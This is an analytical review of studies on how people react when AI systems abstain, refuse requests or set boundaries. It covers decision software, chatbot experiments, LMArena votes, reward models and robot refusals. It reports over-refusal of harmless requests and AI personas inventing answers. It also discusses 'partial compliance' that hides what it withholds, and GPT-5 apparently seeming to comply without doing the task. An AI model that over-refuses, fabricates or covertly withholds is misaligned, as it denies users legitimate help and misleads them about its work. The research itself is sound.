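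## When a system says it does not know

If a chatbot asks Ruth whether she is employed or self-employed, she waits a little longer for her answer, but if it says "I don't know", she has to look elsewhere or do without. Abstaining inconveniences the user more than hedging or asking a question. In experiments so far, people have strongly disliked individual abstentions, but most have not rated the system lower for them.

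### Software that left some labels blank

An early test used decision-support software, which suggests a decision and leaves the choice to a person. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people in Britain to decide, with the help of such a program, whether each of 30 phrases described a laptop or a jacket. They analysed the replies of 108 participants. The phrases came from people's descriptions of a laptop or jacket they wanted. Twenty were clear, such as a request for lots of memory, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

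The program labelled all the clear phrases correctly. On the ambiguous ones, one group of participants saw correct labels, another saw wrong labels, and a third saw none. The researchers told the third group beforehand that the program couldn't reach a decision on some phrases.

| | Correct labels | No labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy on ambiguous phrases | 76% | 69% | 42% |
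| Perceived competence of the software (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.58 | 5.75 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.72 | 5.88 |
| Perceived performance (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.89 | 5.75 |

Papenmeier and colleagues measured perceived competence separately, by asking how qualified, experienced and competent the software seemed. None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that abstaining need not harm a system's credibility.

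But people also rated the software that mislabelled a third of the phrases just as competent as the software that got every one right. Since the ratings didn't distinguish those two, it isn't surprising that they didn't distinguish the abstaining software from either. Participants probably judged all three versions by the clear phrases, where they could see that the labels were correct. With only about 36 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a difference of half a point.

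The effect on participants' own decisions was much clearer. Compared with no labels, correct labels raised their accuracy by only 7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance, while wrong labels lowered it by 27. Yet 56% of those who saw wrong labels said the suggestions hadn't affected their choices.

The software abstained only on phrases that people also found hard to classify. A participant who read the phrase about quality could see why the software had not labelled it. Adults in the experiments on virtuous ignorance could likewise see why nobody would know how many leaves are in a park. But people who ask a chatbot a factual question often can't tell whether it should have known the answer.

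### A false answer or none

Nahar and colleagues studied that situation with 599 American adults. They took 36 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance from TruthfulQA, a standard test for language models, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true and a false answer to each. Every participant saw 18 of the questions, with a reply that appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing it. The number of abstentions varied:

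| | True answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Few abstentions | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Many abstentions | 7 | 7 | 4 |

When the system abstained, some participants saw only a statement that it was unable to answer the question. Others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. There were five groups of about 120 people. One group saw no abstentions, and each of the other four saw one of two levels of abstention, with or without reasons.

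In all four groups that saw abstentions, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with abstentions. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers scored on average nearly two points higher than abstentions, even though half the answers were false.

People also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they didn't prefer a false answer to none simply because they noticed no difference. But they didn't necessarily know the false answers were false. The average accuracy rating was 3.5 out of 5, and the gap between true and false answers was about 0.8, so true answers averaged roughly 3.9 and false ones roughly 3.1, which suggests that a typical false answer seemed moderately accurate. Someone who thinks an answer has a fair chance of being right may reasonably find it more satisfying than no answer, especially when a mistake would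 have no consequences for them.

The satisfaction question may also have lowered the scores for abstentions, because it was about "the AI's answer" and an abstention contains no answer. A participant could rate an abstention 1 out of 5 while believing that the system was right not to guess. The result still matters, because developers often collect ratings of single replies and use them in training.

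In real use, a plausible false answer can do harm. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which people asked personas, fictional characters generated by AI, unanswerable questions. The personas made up an answer in 52% of cases, and people accepted more than half of those answers.

### How often, and with what reason

Giving a reason for abstaining improved people's satisfaction more when abstentions were rare, and a statistical test confirmed this difference. When people saw two abstentions among 18 replies, their satisfaction with them averaged 1.23 without a reason and 1.91 with one. When they saw four, the averages were 1.24 and 1.41, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

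When the system gave no reason for abstaining, people were about equally dissatisfied whether it abstained twice or four times. Their ratings were already so close to the minimum that they had little room to fall.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that a reason can excuse an occasional failure but not repeated ones. Repeated wording is another possible explanation. People who saw two explained abstentions read each of the two reasons once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. The second time, a stock phrase about conflicting information may have sounded like an automatic excuse. If so, a system that gave a specific reason each time might keep more of the benefit, but the experiment didn't include one.

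The researchers also checked whether giving reasons made the system seem surer about abstaining. They found no reliable evidence that it did, so the extra satisfaction must have come from something else. Participants may have thought it more polite or more useful for the system to explain why it abstained.

Abstentions left people slightly less satisfied, even when the system gave reasons. Across all 18 replies, average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group that saw no abstentions and 3.21 in the group that saw two with reasons, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The system that did not abstain gave nine false answers, and the other gave eight.

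### Reputation after an abstention

Participants' overall ratings of the system, which combined competence with qualities such as likability, did not differ significantly between the five groups. People could strongly dislike two or four of a system's replies and still rate it about as highly as others rated a system that answered everything.

This is good news for developers who worry that an occasional "I don't know" will ruin a chatbot's reputation, but it doesn't support the idea that abstaining makes a system look intelligent. If people took abstention as a sign of good judgement, they might rate the system higher and put more faith in the answers it did give. Nahar and colleagues directly tested whether abstaining increased people's faith in a system's other answers. People did not think these answers were more accurate than those of a system that never abstained, or that the system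 was more confident in them.

The overall ratings averaged a mediocre 3.28 out of 5, and every version of the system gave as many false answers as true ones. If a system were usually right, people might be more forgiving of an abstention because of its record, or more surprised that it didn't know. Each participant also saw only one version, so the ratings don't show which version people would choose if they could compare.

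Ratings also varied with participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured it by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people who scored high (one standard deviation above the average), the system that never abstained got an overall rating 0.41 points higher than the systems that abstained. People with average or low scores showed no significant preference.

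Almost everyone disliked the abstentions about equally, although the researchers had expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with each one. Those people did, however, also lower their opinion of the system, while others apparently didn't.

People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. Since they were also the people who most preferred a system that always answered, a developer who removed abstentions to please them would expose them to more errors that they were likely to miss.

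Nahar and colleagues treated the need for closure as a lasting trait, but circumstances could plausibly have a similar effect. Ruth might tolerate an "I don't know" in March and resent it on the evening of the tax deadline. The study's participants had no deadline and had not asked the questions themselves.

### Advice after a silence

A system's abstention can also change how people treat its later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. They recruited 600 Americans and analysed the responses of the 455 who passed their checks.

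Each participant made eight decisions, each with four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the adviser had been right.

For one group, the AI gave advice on every decision. For the other, it displayed only "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. This group read that the adviser was selective and made recommendations when its input was judged to be beneficial. For both groups, the AI's advice on the last two decisions was always a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

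Wolczynski and colleagues expected the result to depend on how people saw their own ability. They compared the 115 participants who rated their financial skills most highly with the other 340.

| | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts who accepted the later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental effort reported by self-perceived experts (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
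| Mental effort reported by others (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Selective advice was associated with higher acceptance among self-perceived experts and slightly lower acceptance among everyone else. Its effect was about 19 percentage points more favourable among self-perceived experts, and this difference (the interaction) was statistically significant (1.047 in log-odds, p = 0.016). The drop among the others was not significant in the main model (estimate −0.264, standard error 0.228), so chance could easily have produced it.

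These "experts" were participants who rated themselves as skilled. When Wolczynski and colleagues used participants' actual accuracy instead, they found no such interaction. The difference was also larger under a stricter definition of "expert", but no longer significant under either of two looser ones.

The percentages compare separate groups of people, so they don't mean that anyone became more willing to accept advice. A further analysis suggests that the main change was a fall in acceptance among the self-perceived experts who always got advice. It covered just 182 decisions, all cases in which self-perceived experts had first chosen a poor option. Before any advice was withheld, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates, 57% with constant advice and 61% with selective advice. Afterwards the rates were 41% and 67%. Constant advice may therefore have worn people out, while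 selective advice kept the others willing to listen.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort. A person who trusts her own judgement has to weigh every recommendation against it, and a silent adviser spares her that effort. People who considered themselves experts did report less effort with the selective adviser. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised these experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They also measured effort after the decisions, so they can't be sure that the reduced effort came before the acceptance.

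The study offers no evidence that people followed the selective adviser because they thought more highly of it. After each recommendation, participants rated their confidence in it. Selective advice did not significantly raise these ratings among self-perceived experts or anyone else, even though the self-perceived experts relied more on the adviser. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, too, withholding some answers didn't make the remaining ones seem more credible.

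### Silence compared with contradiction

On the two decisions where the selective adviser said nothing, the other adviser recommended the alternative good option, whatever the participant had chosen. Participants who had already made a good choice were told to consider a different one, with no indication that their own was just as good.

As a result, the adviser disagreed with people who always got advice an average of 3.05 times in the first six decisions, compared with 1.02 times for people who got selective advice. The experiment therefore compared withholding advice with giving advice that contradicted the person. Self-perceived experts may have stopped listening because the adviser kept disagreeing with them. If so, an adviser that spoke every time but often agreed might have kept their attention as well as a selective one did.

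Wolczynski and colleagues found that, among the 55 self-perceived experts who always got advice, those who had encountered more disagreements were no less likely to accept advice later. Acceptance fell further among those with three disagreements or fewer (from 57% to 38%) than among those with more (from 57% to 46%). The difference between self-perceived experts and others also remained when the researchers controlled for the number of disagreements.

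These checks make the explanation less likely but can't rule it out. By design, everyone who always got advice met the two added disagreements, so the checks couldn't compare people whom the adviser had contradicted unnecessarily with people whom it hadn't. Any other disagreements came when the adviser corrected a poor choice, which means the checks compared people who had needed more correction with people who had needed less. Fifty-five people is also a small sample for detecting such an effect. A third group, whose adviser endorsed good choices on those two decisions, would have separated the effect of silence from the effect of being spared contradiction.

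### Abstaining at random

In both recent experiments, the researchers decided at random when the system would abstain. Nahar and colleagues rotated the abstentions across the questions, and Wolczynski and colleagues picked two of the four decisions by chance. This sensibly isolates people's reaction to abstention, because a system that abstained only on hard questions would differ in several ways from the system it was compared with. But it also means that people could not notice skill in choosing when to abstain, because neither system had any.

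In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the system that abstained on four of 18 questions got seven of its 14 answers right. That is 50%, the same as the system that never abstained, so participants who saw no difference in accuracy between the two systems' answers were correct. If a system would answer nine of 18 questions wrongly but abstains on four of those nine, it gets nine of its 14 answers right, or 64%, and users would be correct to consider its answers more reliable than those of a system that always answered. The finding therefore shows that people don't assume a system has good judgement merely because it sometimes abstains, but it can't show that they overlook good judgement in a machine.

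Wolczynski and colleagues' adviser was even further from real discernment, because all its advice was good, including the two recommendations it withheld. Its instructions implied that those two wouldn't have helped, and participants got no feedback that would have shown otherwise. The experiment therefore measured how people react to a system that claims to be selective. In an exploratory analysis, people who considered themselves experts made more correct final choices with selective advice, but because the advice was always good, accepting more of it could only help. If some of it had been bad, the same willingness to listen could have led to more mistakes.

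A better experiment would compare two systems that abstain equally often, one at random and the other on the questions it would get wrong, and let people discover how good the answers are. If people came to prefer the second system, that would show they can recognise well-judged abstention. Papenmeier and colleagues' software abstained appropriately, but they had no version that abstained incorrectly for comparison. They proposed studying incorrect abstention next.

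### "I don't know" at work

AVA, an assistant that draws on World Bank reports, deliberately abstains from answering some questions. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial with more than 2,200 people in 116 countries, mostly policy and development professionals from outside the bank. Most of the researchers worked for the World Bank.

AVA searches its library for relevant passages and drafts an answer. A second model then checks each claim against the passages. It measures what share of the claims has direct support and how well separate sources agree. If either score is too low, or there is too little evidence for a full answer, AVA says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask the question.

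Most of the 20 users the researchers interviewed welcomed this. One said of AVA, "It does not fabricate, that's the credibility of AVA." Another contrasted it with general chatbots that answer even when they aren't sure. The users were writing policy papers and preparing for meetings, where an invented statistic could embarrass them, so they had more to lose from a false answer than Nahar and colleagues' participants did.

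Some also found the abstentions useful. One researcher said "I don't know" was "half of the answer to what I am looking for", because it pointed to a gap in the research. If a search of thousands of reports finds nothing on a subject, that suggests few people at the World Bank have studied it. He would learn much less from the same answer from a general chatbot, since he wouldn't know where it had looked.

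Other professionals interviewed about AVA were less impressed. Two saw abstention as a limitation of the system rather than a sign of caution. One of them said that if AVA kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third thought the phrase sounded "so rude" and would have preferred a suggestion such as "do you mean?".

AVA's library held only about 50 reports at the start of the trial, and AVA declined between 40% and 70% of queries. In July 2025 the World Bank expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there. The standard of evidence did not change, so the early abstentions were as principled as the later ones, but this mattered little to users who got no answer to half their questions.

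Karnatak and colleagues conclude that users saw abstention as a limitation until the library was large enough, and as caution afterwards. This is plausible, and some interviewees said they had turned to other tools because of repeated abstentions. But the researchers didn't measure the same users' opinions before and after the expansion, and the larger library also made AVA more useful in other ways. Nahar and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question, because its highest rate was 22%. People's overall opinion of a system may hold steady at that rate but fall sharply at 60%.

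The interviewees were volunteers, and probably more enthusiastic about AVA than most users. Across the trial, 73% of users tried AVA in only one session, and someone who stopped using it after an "I don't know" would be unlikely to give an interview. In a survey at the end, 82% of 118 users agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy, but that figure has the same bias. It also reflects other reasons to trust AVA, including the World Bank's reputation and links to the exact page behind each claim. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees gave those links the top rating for usefulness.

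Several interviewees wanted AVA to do more after reporting that it had no answer. One had asked about one region and got information about another. He suggested that AVA say it had found nothing on his region and then ask for a year, a mineral or a government agency to narrow the search. Others wanted it to direct them to a different source. Nahar and colleagues' system gave reasons for abstaining but offered no such help, so its low satisfaction scores may not apply to a system that also directs users where to look next.

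## When a system refuses on principle

AVA's users could blame an "I don't know" on a small library, but users can't explain a policy refusal that way, because the system could have carried out the request. The largest body of evidence on how people react to these refusals comes from a public website where visitors vote on chatbots' replies.

### A vote between two anonymous replies

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, opened in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group drawn from several universities. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor types any request and the site shows replies from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie, or both being bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

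The site then turns the votes into a ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a score, and the chance that a model with score x beats one with score y is

1 / (1 + e^(y − x)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a model that leads by 1 has a chance of about 73%. The formula doesn't include the reason a model lost, so a vote against a sensible refusal lowers the model's score just as a vote against a false answer would.

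By January 2024, people had cast about 240,000 votes, and with about 90,000 voters that averaged fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations, and an automatic moderation tool flagged 3% of the requests as unsafe. The vote total had passed 3 million when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

Researchers know less about why people visit. Arena offers free use of leading models, and Chiang and colleagues saw voting rise sharply when they added new models or updated the ranking. Many visitors therefore probably came to try out a chatbot, and fewer came with an urgent task. Visitors also saw two replies at once, so they could often see a refusal beside another chatbot's answer, which someone who uses only one chatbot may never see.

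### How refusals fared in the vote

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with one request and two replies. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program to sort the rest. The program agreed with his labels on 88% of the replies he had set aside for testing.

Pasch's "ethical refusals" are policy refusals. His "technical refusals" include abstentions and cases where a system lacks a tool or live data, such as today's gold price. If a reply gave both kinds of reason, he counted it as an ethical refusal. He also identified "disclaimers", in which the system mentioned an ethical concern or a limitation but still attempted the task.

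| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch calls the drop in wins a "refusal penalty". When he controlled for which models were competing and for features of the replies such as length, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

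The penalty for each refusal is large, but it has little effect on the overall win rate of a model that seldom refuses. If a model made ethical refusals in 3% of its replies and won 8% of those votes instead of 36%, its overall win rate would fall by less than one percentage point. A developer could accept that, although it might matter when the top models are nearly tied.

People were slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged requests, compared with 7% and 55% on the rest. The unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games, so some of those refusals were probably over-refusals.

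Refusals of requests involving hate speech or illegal activity did best, but they won only 15% to 17% of the time and lost far more often. The hate speech figure is based on only 41 replies. The person who made the request also cast the vote, so these votes can't show what anyone else would have thought of the refusal.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer and when they were closer in meaning to the request, for example because they discussed its subject instead of using a stock phrase. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity with one 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, similarity helped a little more and length made no clear difference.

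Pasch takes this as a reason to give context and alternatives. But across all types of reply, the same increase in length was associated with a rise of about 8 points, so people may have preferred longer text in general. He also didn't assign the wording at random, and a longer refusal may have contained more useful information.

### What strict rules cost a company

A user who expects a refusal might choose another chatbot, or not ask at all. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena data to jointly estimate people's preference for making risky requests and their choice of the system that gives the best reply when some systems may refuse.

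Researchers found that proprietary systems, which companies control, gave better replies and had larger market shares than open-source ones, even though they refused more often. The stricter rules helped weaker rivals, which could compete for the risky requests that the stronger systems turned down.

In an invented example, two chatbots compete for 100 requests, and the better one wins 70% of those that both answer. If the better one refuses five risky requests that its rival answers, it wins 66.5 of the 100 and the rival gets 33.5. If a law then made both refuse those five, they would compete for 95, and the better one would again have 70% of the market. This is why Kireyev and Vitorino warn that imposing the same moderation policy on every system could strengthen the companies that already lead.

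The result suggests that people put up with some refusals from a system that is otherwise better, but it doesn't show that they admire the refusals. The shares also come from a model of votes on a free website, where people can switch systems at no cost. Someone who pays for one chatbot might react differently.

### Softer ways to say no

Experiments can vary the wording of a refusal while keeping the request the same. An early example, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), reports two studies, one on refusals due to technical limits and the other on refusals due to social policy. The studies compared a brief denial with factual, opinionated and diverting refusals. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the diverting style.

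In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted some of these styles for a larger experiment, in which 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies in all. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots. The questions sounded neutral, but the researchers told participants to imagine an innocent motive for one and a harmful motive for the other. For instance, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence of a crime.

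The chatbots gave some participants full answers to the innocent requests and refused the harmful ones. For the others, they did the reverse. Besides full answers, there were four styles of reply:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with a reason;
- redirection, which declined the request but offered related information;
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable details and never mentioned that it was holding anything back.

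Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several questions. Full answers averaged about 5.5 for satisfaction, and the other styles differed from full answers as follows:

| | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
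| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a flat refusal on every measure. Giving a reason also reduced the damage, but by much less. Redirection, the style closest to the diverting denials in Wester and colleagues' studies, did no better overall than giving a reason.

### Whether the motive mattered

The imagined motive accounted for only 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the replies, compared with 22% for the style of reply. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into wording refusals well and less into detecting what users intend.

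But this overall effect is tiny because two opposite effects nearly cancel out when averaged over all the replies. Adding up the coefficients in the study's more detailed analysis shows that when people's supposed motive was harmful, they rated a full answer about 0.3 points less ethical and a flat refusal about 1.1 points more ethical.

Zheng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis, that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals. They based this on the terms for combinations of motive and style. The analysis also has a separate term for whether the chatbot refused the request it was meant to refuse. When that term is included, people with harmful motives were less dissatisfied than the other group with every style except partial compliance, where the two groups were about equal.

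Even when participants imagined having a harmful motive, they rated a full answer about 1.7 points more ethically appropriate than a flat refusal. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves, which makes this result less alarming. For example, a participant might have imagined writing a speech against vaccines and asked how vaccines work, and an honest answer would hardly have helped with the speech. The researchers also checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. Participants were only playing a part, and nobody could confirm that they stayed in it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would judge a chatbot that gave real help with a crime.

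### Refusing without admitting it

Partial compliance works partly because people don't notice that it is a refusal. Zheng and colleagues designed it to appear cooperative, and participants rated the chatbot's compliance only 1.34 points lower than for a full answer. A flat refusal scored 4.18 points lower. Although partial compliance hid the decision to withhold anything, people found it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason.

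Partial compliance can hurt honest users. If Ruth asks how to recover deleted messages from her own phone and gets three vague paragraphs, she can't tell whether the chatbot is being careful or doesn't know, and she might decide it isn't very good. After an open refusal, she would at least know to look elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask participants how competent the chatbots seemed, so partial compliance could have avoided annoying people but made the chatbots look less able.

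Some newer models already do something similar. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes asking models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. GPT-5 increasingly replied as if it were complying, but didn't do what the user had asked.

Developers could have systems give the safe part of an answer and say openly what they left out. The responses with ethical disclaimers in Pasch's data are fairly similar, since the system stated a concern and attempted the task anyway. They won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, whereas ethical refusals won 4%. Many of the requests that drew disclaimers may have been milder, though, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of disclaimers.

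### What reward models preferred

Developers can't ask people to judge every reply a chatbot produces in training, so they often use a reward model, a program trained on human preferences to score replies. The chatbot then learns to favour the kinds of reply that score highly. Zheng and colleagues gave the five styles of reply to five reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge.

The reward models' scores often conflicted with what people preferred. The models frequently ranked partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing, and several ranked flat refusals first when the request came with a harmful motive. They also disagreed with one another: on a separate set of openly harmful requests, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Nine chatbots the researchers tested seldom used partial compliance, and training on scores like these may be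 part of the reason.

Zheng and colleagues say that reward models undervalue partial compliance, which is true if the aim is to please the person asking. But a reward model that scores a flat refusal higher when someone announces a harmful purpose isn't necessarily wrong, because the person refused is a poor judge of whether the refusal was justified. Reward models also score the text of the reply, so a deliberately vague answer may look like a bad one. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score the styles differently.

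### What people dislike about a refusal

A vote against a refusal could mean that the system seemed less capable, that it seemed to accuse the user, or just that the user got no answer. Pasch's data include the votes but not the reasons for them, though they help narrow the possibilities.

People rated ethical refusals lower than technical ones, even though a technical refusal admits that the system can't do the task. This suggests that they weren't mainly marking systems down for lack of ability. But the two kinds of refusal answered different requests, so the comparison isn't clean. People may have forgiven a chatbot that couldn't give today's gold price because they understood why it couldn't. A fairer test would have the system refuse the same request, once with "I can't" and once with "I won't".

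There is good reason to think that refusals can sound accusing. Li and colleagues draw on politeness research, which treats a refusal as a threat to a person's "face", the image they present to others. People usually soften the threat by apologising, hedging or explaining. The chatbots Li and colleagues tested instead tended to describe the request as wrong, and made amends mainly by offering safer alternatives. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots often begin a refusal apologetically and then become more moralistic.

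An accusing tone explains only part of the reaction. Ethical disclaimers also raise a moral concern, yet they did about as well as technical disclaimers when each was compared with ordinary answers. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people felt more hurt or bothered by flat refusals, which contained no moral criticism, than by refusals that gave a reason. Some may have inferred an accusation from the lack of a reason. The simplest explanation is that people mostly minded getting no answer, and that a moral objection made this worse.

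In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal affected how people felt about the chatbot as well as the reply, cutting their willingness to use it again by almost 3 points out of 7. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on abstentions, ratings of the whole system hardly changed, perhaps because people saw 18 replies before rating it. Zheng and colleagues asked after every reply, when the refusal was fresh. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on mental health support, argues for studying refusals as experiences that develop over a conversation, which neither the Arena data nor Zheng and colleagues' experiment could capture.

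People's general opinions of refusal are more mixed than their votes. At the end of the session, Nahar and colleagues asked participants whether they saw an AI system's refusal to answer as a sign of failure, and whether they saw it as a sign of integrity. The average answer to each question was close to 3 out of 5. Answers on integrity had little correlation with those on failure and frustration, so thinking a refusal shows integrity doesn't seem to stop someone from finding it annoying.

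### People who did not ask

Suppose Ruth's 15-year-old son asks a chatbot how to make a convincing fake ID. It refuses, so he asks a rival, which tells him. He would vote for the rival on the Arena, but Ruth, looking over his shoulder, might well think better of the chatbot that refused.

The person who makes a request benefits from an answer, but the answer may harm others. A parent, a school choosing software for its pupils or a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers could therefore value a refusal that the user resents. If so, the refusal penalty describes only part of the public, and votes like those on the Arena would leave out many of the people with the most reason to approve of refusals.

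Some evidence suggests that onlookers approve of refusals. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), readers of short stories about unsafe commands gave a robot 2.84 out of 7 for trust when it obeyed and more than 6 when it refused with empathy or a constructive suggestion. But the commands were unsafe and the readers wanted nothing from the robot, so they had little reason to side with the person giving the order.

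Onlookers may also care whether a system is applying a moral rule or making a moral judgement. In one study from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered AI in one role or the other. Preference for AI averaged 47 when it ensured compliance with moral rules and 34 when it made moral decisions. People who favoured AI for compliance often said it had no ulterior motives. This suggests that parents might accept "the school's rules don't allow that" more readily than "that would be wrong", but the study didn't compare refusals.

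Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which parents judge a chatbot's refusal to their own child, or in which an onlooker and the person who was refused rate the same reply. Without such experiments, the case for third-party trust rests mostly on stories about robots and on what seems likely.

Institutions can also object to restraint. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* faults models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for being significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, worried that users were losing access to legitimate criticism and had little way of knowing why. A parent might react similarly if a chatbot refused to help her son with an essay on a dictator.

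## When a system sets boundaries

A chatbot that refuses to help Ruth's son make a fake ID has turned down one request. If it adds that it will never help with forged documents, and keeps to that however he rewords the question, it has set a boundary. He might think it clever for seeing through his rewording. He might also feel that it has a will of its own, but that differs from seeming intelligent. A cat that ignores its owner's calls gives the same impression, and few people would take that as proof of intelligence.

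### Intelligence, agency and likeability

Researchers who study how people see robots often use the Godspeed questionnaire. Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009) proposed its five scales in *Measurement Instruments for the Anthropomorphism, Animacy, Likeability, Perceived Intelligence, and Perceived Safety of Robots*. The scales cover how human, alive, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems. Participants rate the robot between two opposite words, such as "ignorant" and "knowledgeable".

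The intelligence scale also includes the pair "irresponsible" and "responsible". A robot that refuses to steal could therefore score higher on intelligence because people approve of its conduct, even if they think it no better at solving problems. *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, notes that the original paper reported how consistent the scales were but didn't test whether they measured what they were supposed to or whether the items formed five separate scales. Whether the scales are separate matters here because Nahar and colleagues found that ratings of a chatbot's competence and likability behaved as a single measure.

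Agency is harder to separate from intelligence. Psychologists often divide the mental capacities that people attribute to others into agency (reasoning and planning) and experience (feeling). *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) calls the first dimension "intelligence" and measures it with items that include choosing and deciding as well as memory and reasoning. A system that refuses a request could score higher on this measure just because it seems to have made a choice.

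Likeability depends on how pleasant people find a system, while obedience depends only on what the system does. A robot could become less obedient and less likeable while seeming more intelligent, so a study that measures only one of these qualities can't show how the others changed.

### Why a robot might reject a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five questions for a robot to consider before it accepts an instruction:

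- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it now, given its other goals?
- Does its social role oblige it to obey this person?
- Would doing it break a rule or moral principle?

A "no" to either of the first two means "I can't", and a "no" to the third means "not now". The fourth covers people who lack the authority to give the order, and the fifth covers orders that nobody should give.

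Their software turns the last two questions into a rule. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue it and not permitted to leave it undone. A supervisor's wish normally creates the obligation, although some goals are reserved for an administrator. The robot is permitted to decline any goal that could harm someone, including itself.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing near an edge. When a person ordered it to walk forward, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot obeyed the next command to walk.

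The two refusals had different causes. The first time, the robot accepted the goal and began the walking routine, which stopped when its sonar found nothing ahead. By the second time it had stored that fact, so it rejected the goal before trying. The promise to catch it counted as an exception to the safety rule. The boundary therefore depended on the person's honesty, since someone who had no intention of catching the robot could have made the same promise.

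The robot said "cannot", but Briggs and Scheutz describe it as capable of carrying out the command. As with the chatbots that Li and colleagues tested, the wording did not reliably show whether the machine was unable or unwilling. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, point out that inability and unwillingness can be the same thing in robots, because engineers may have made a robot unable to act unethically.

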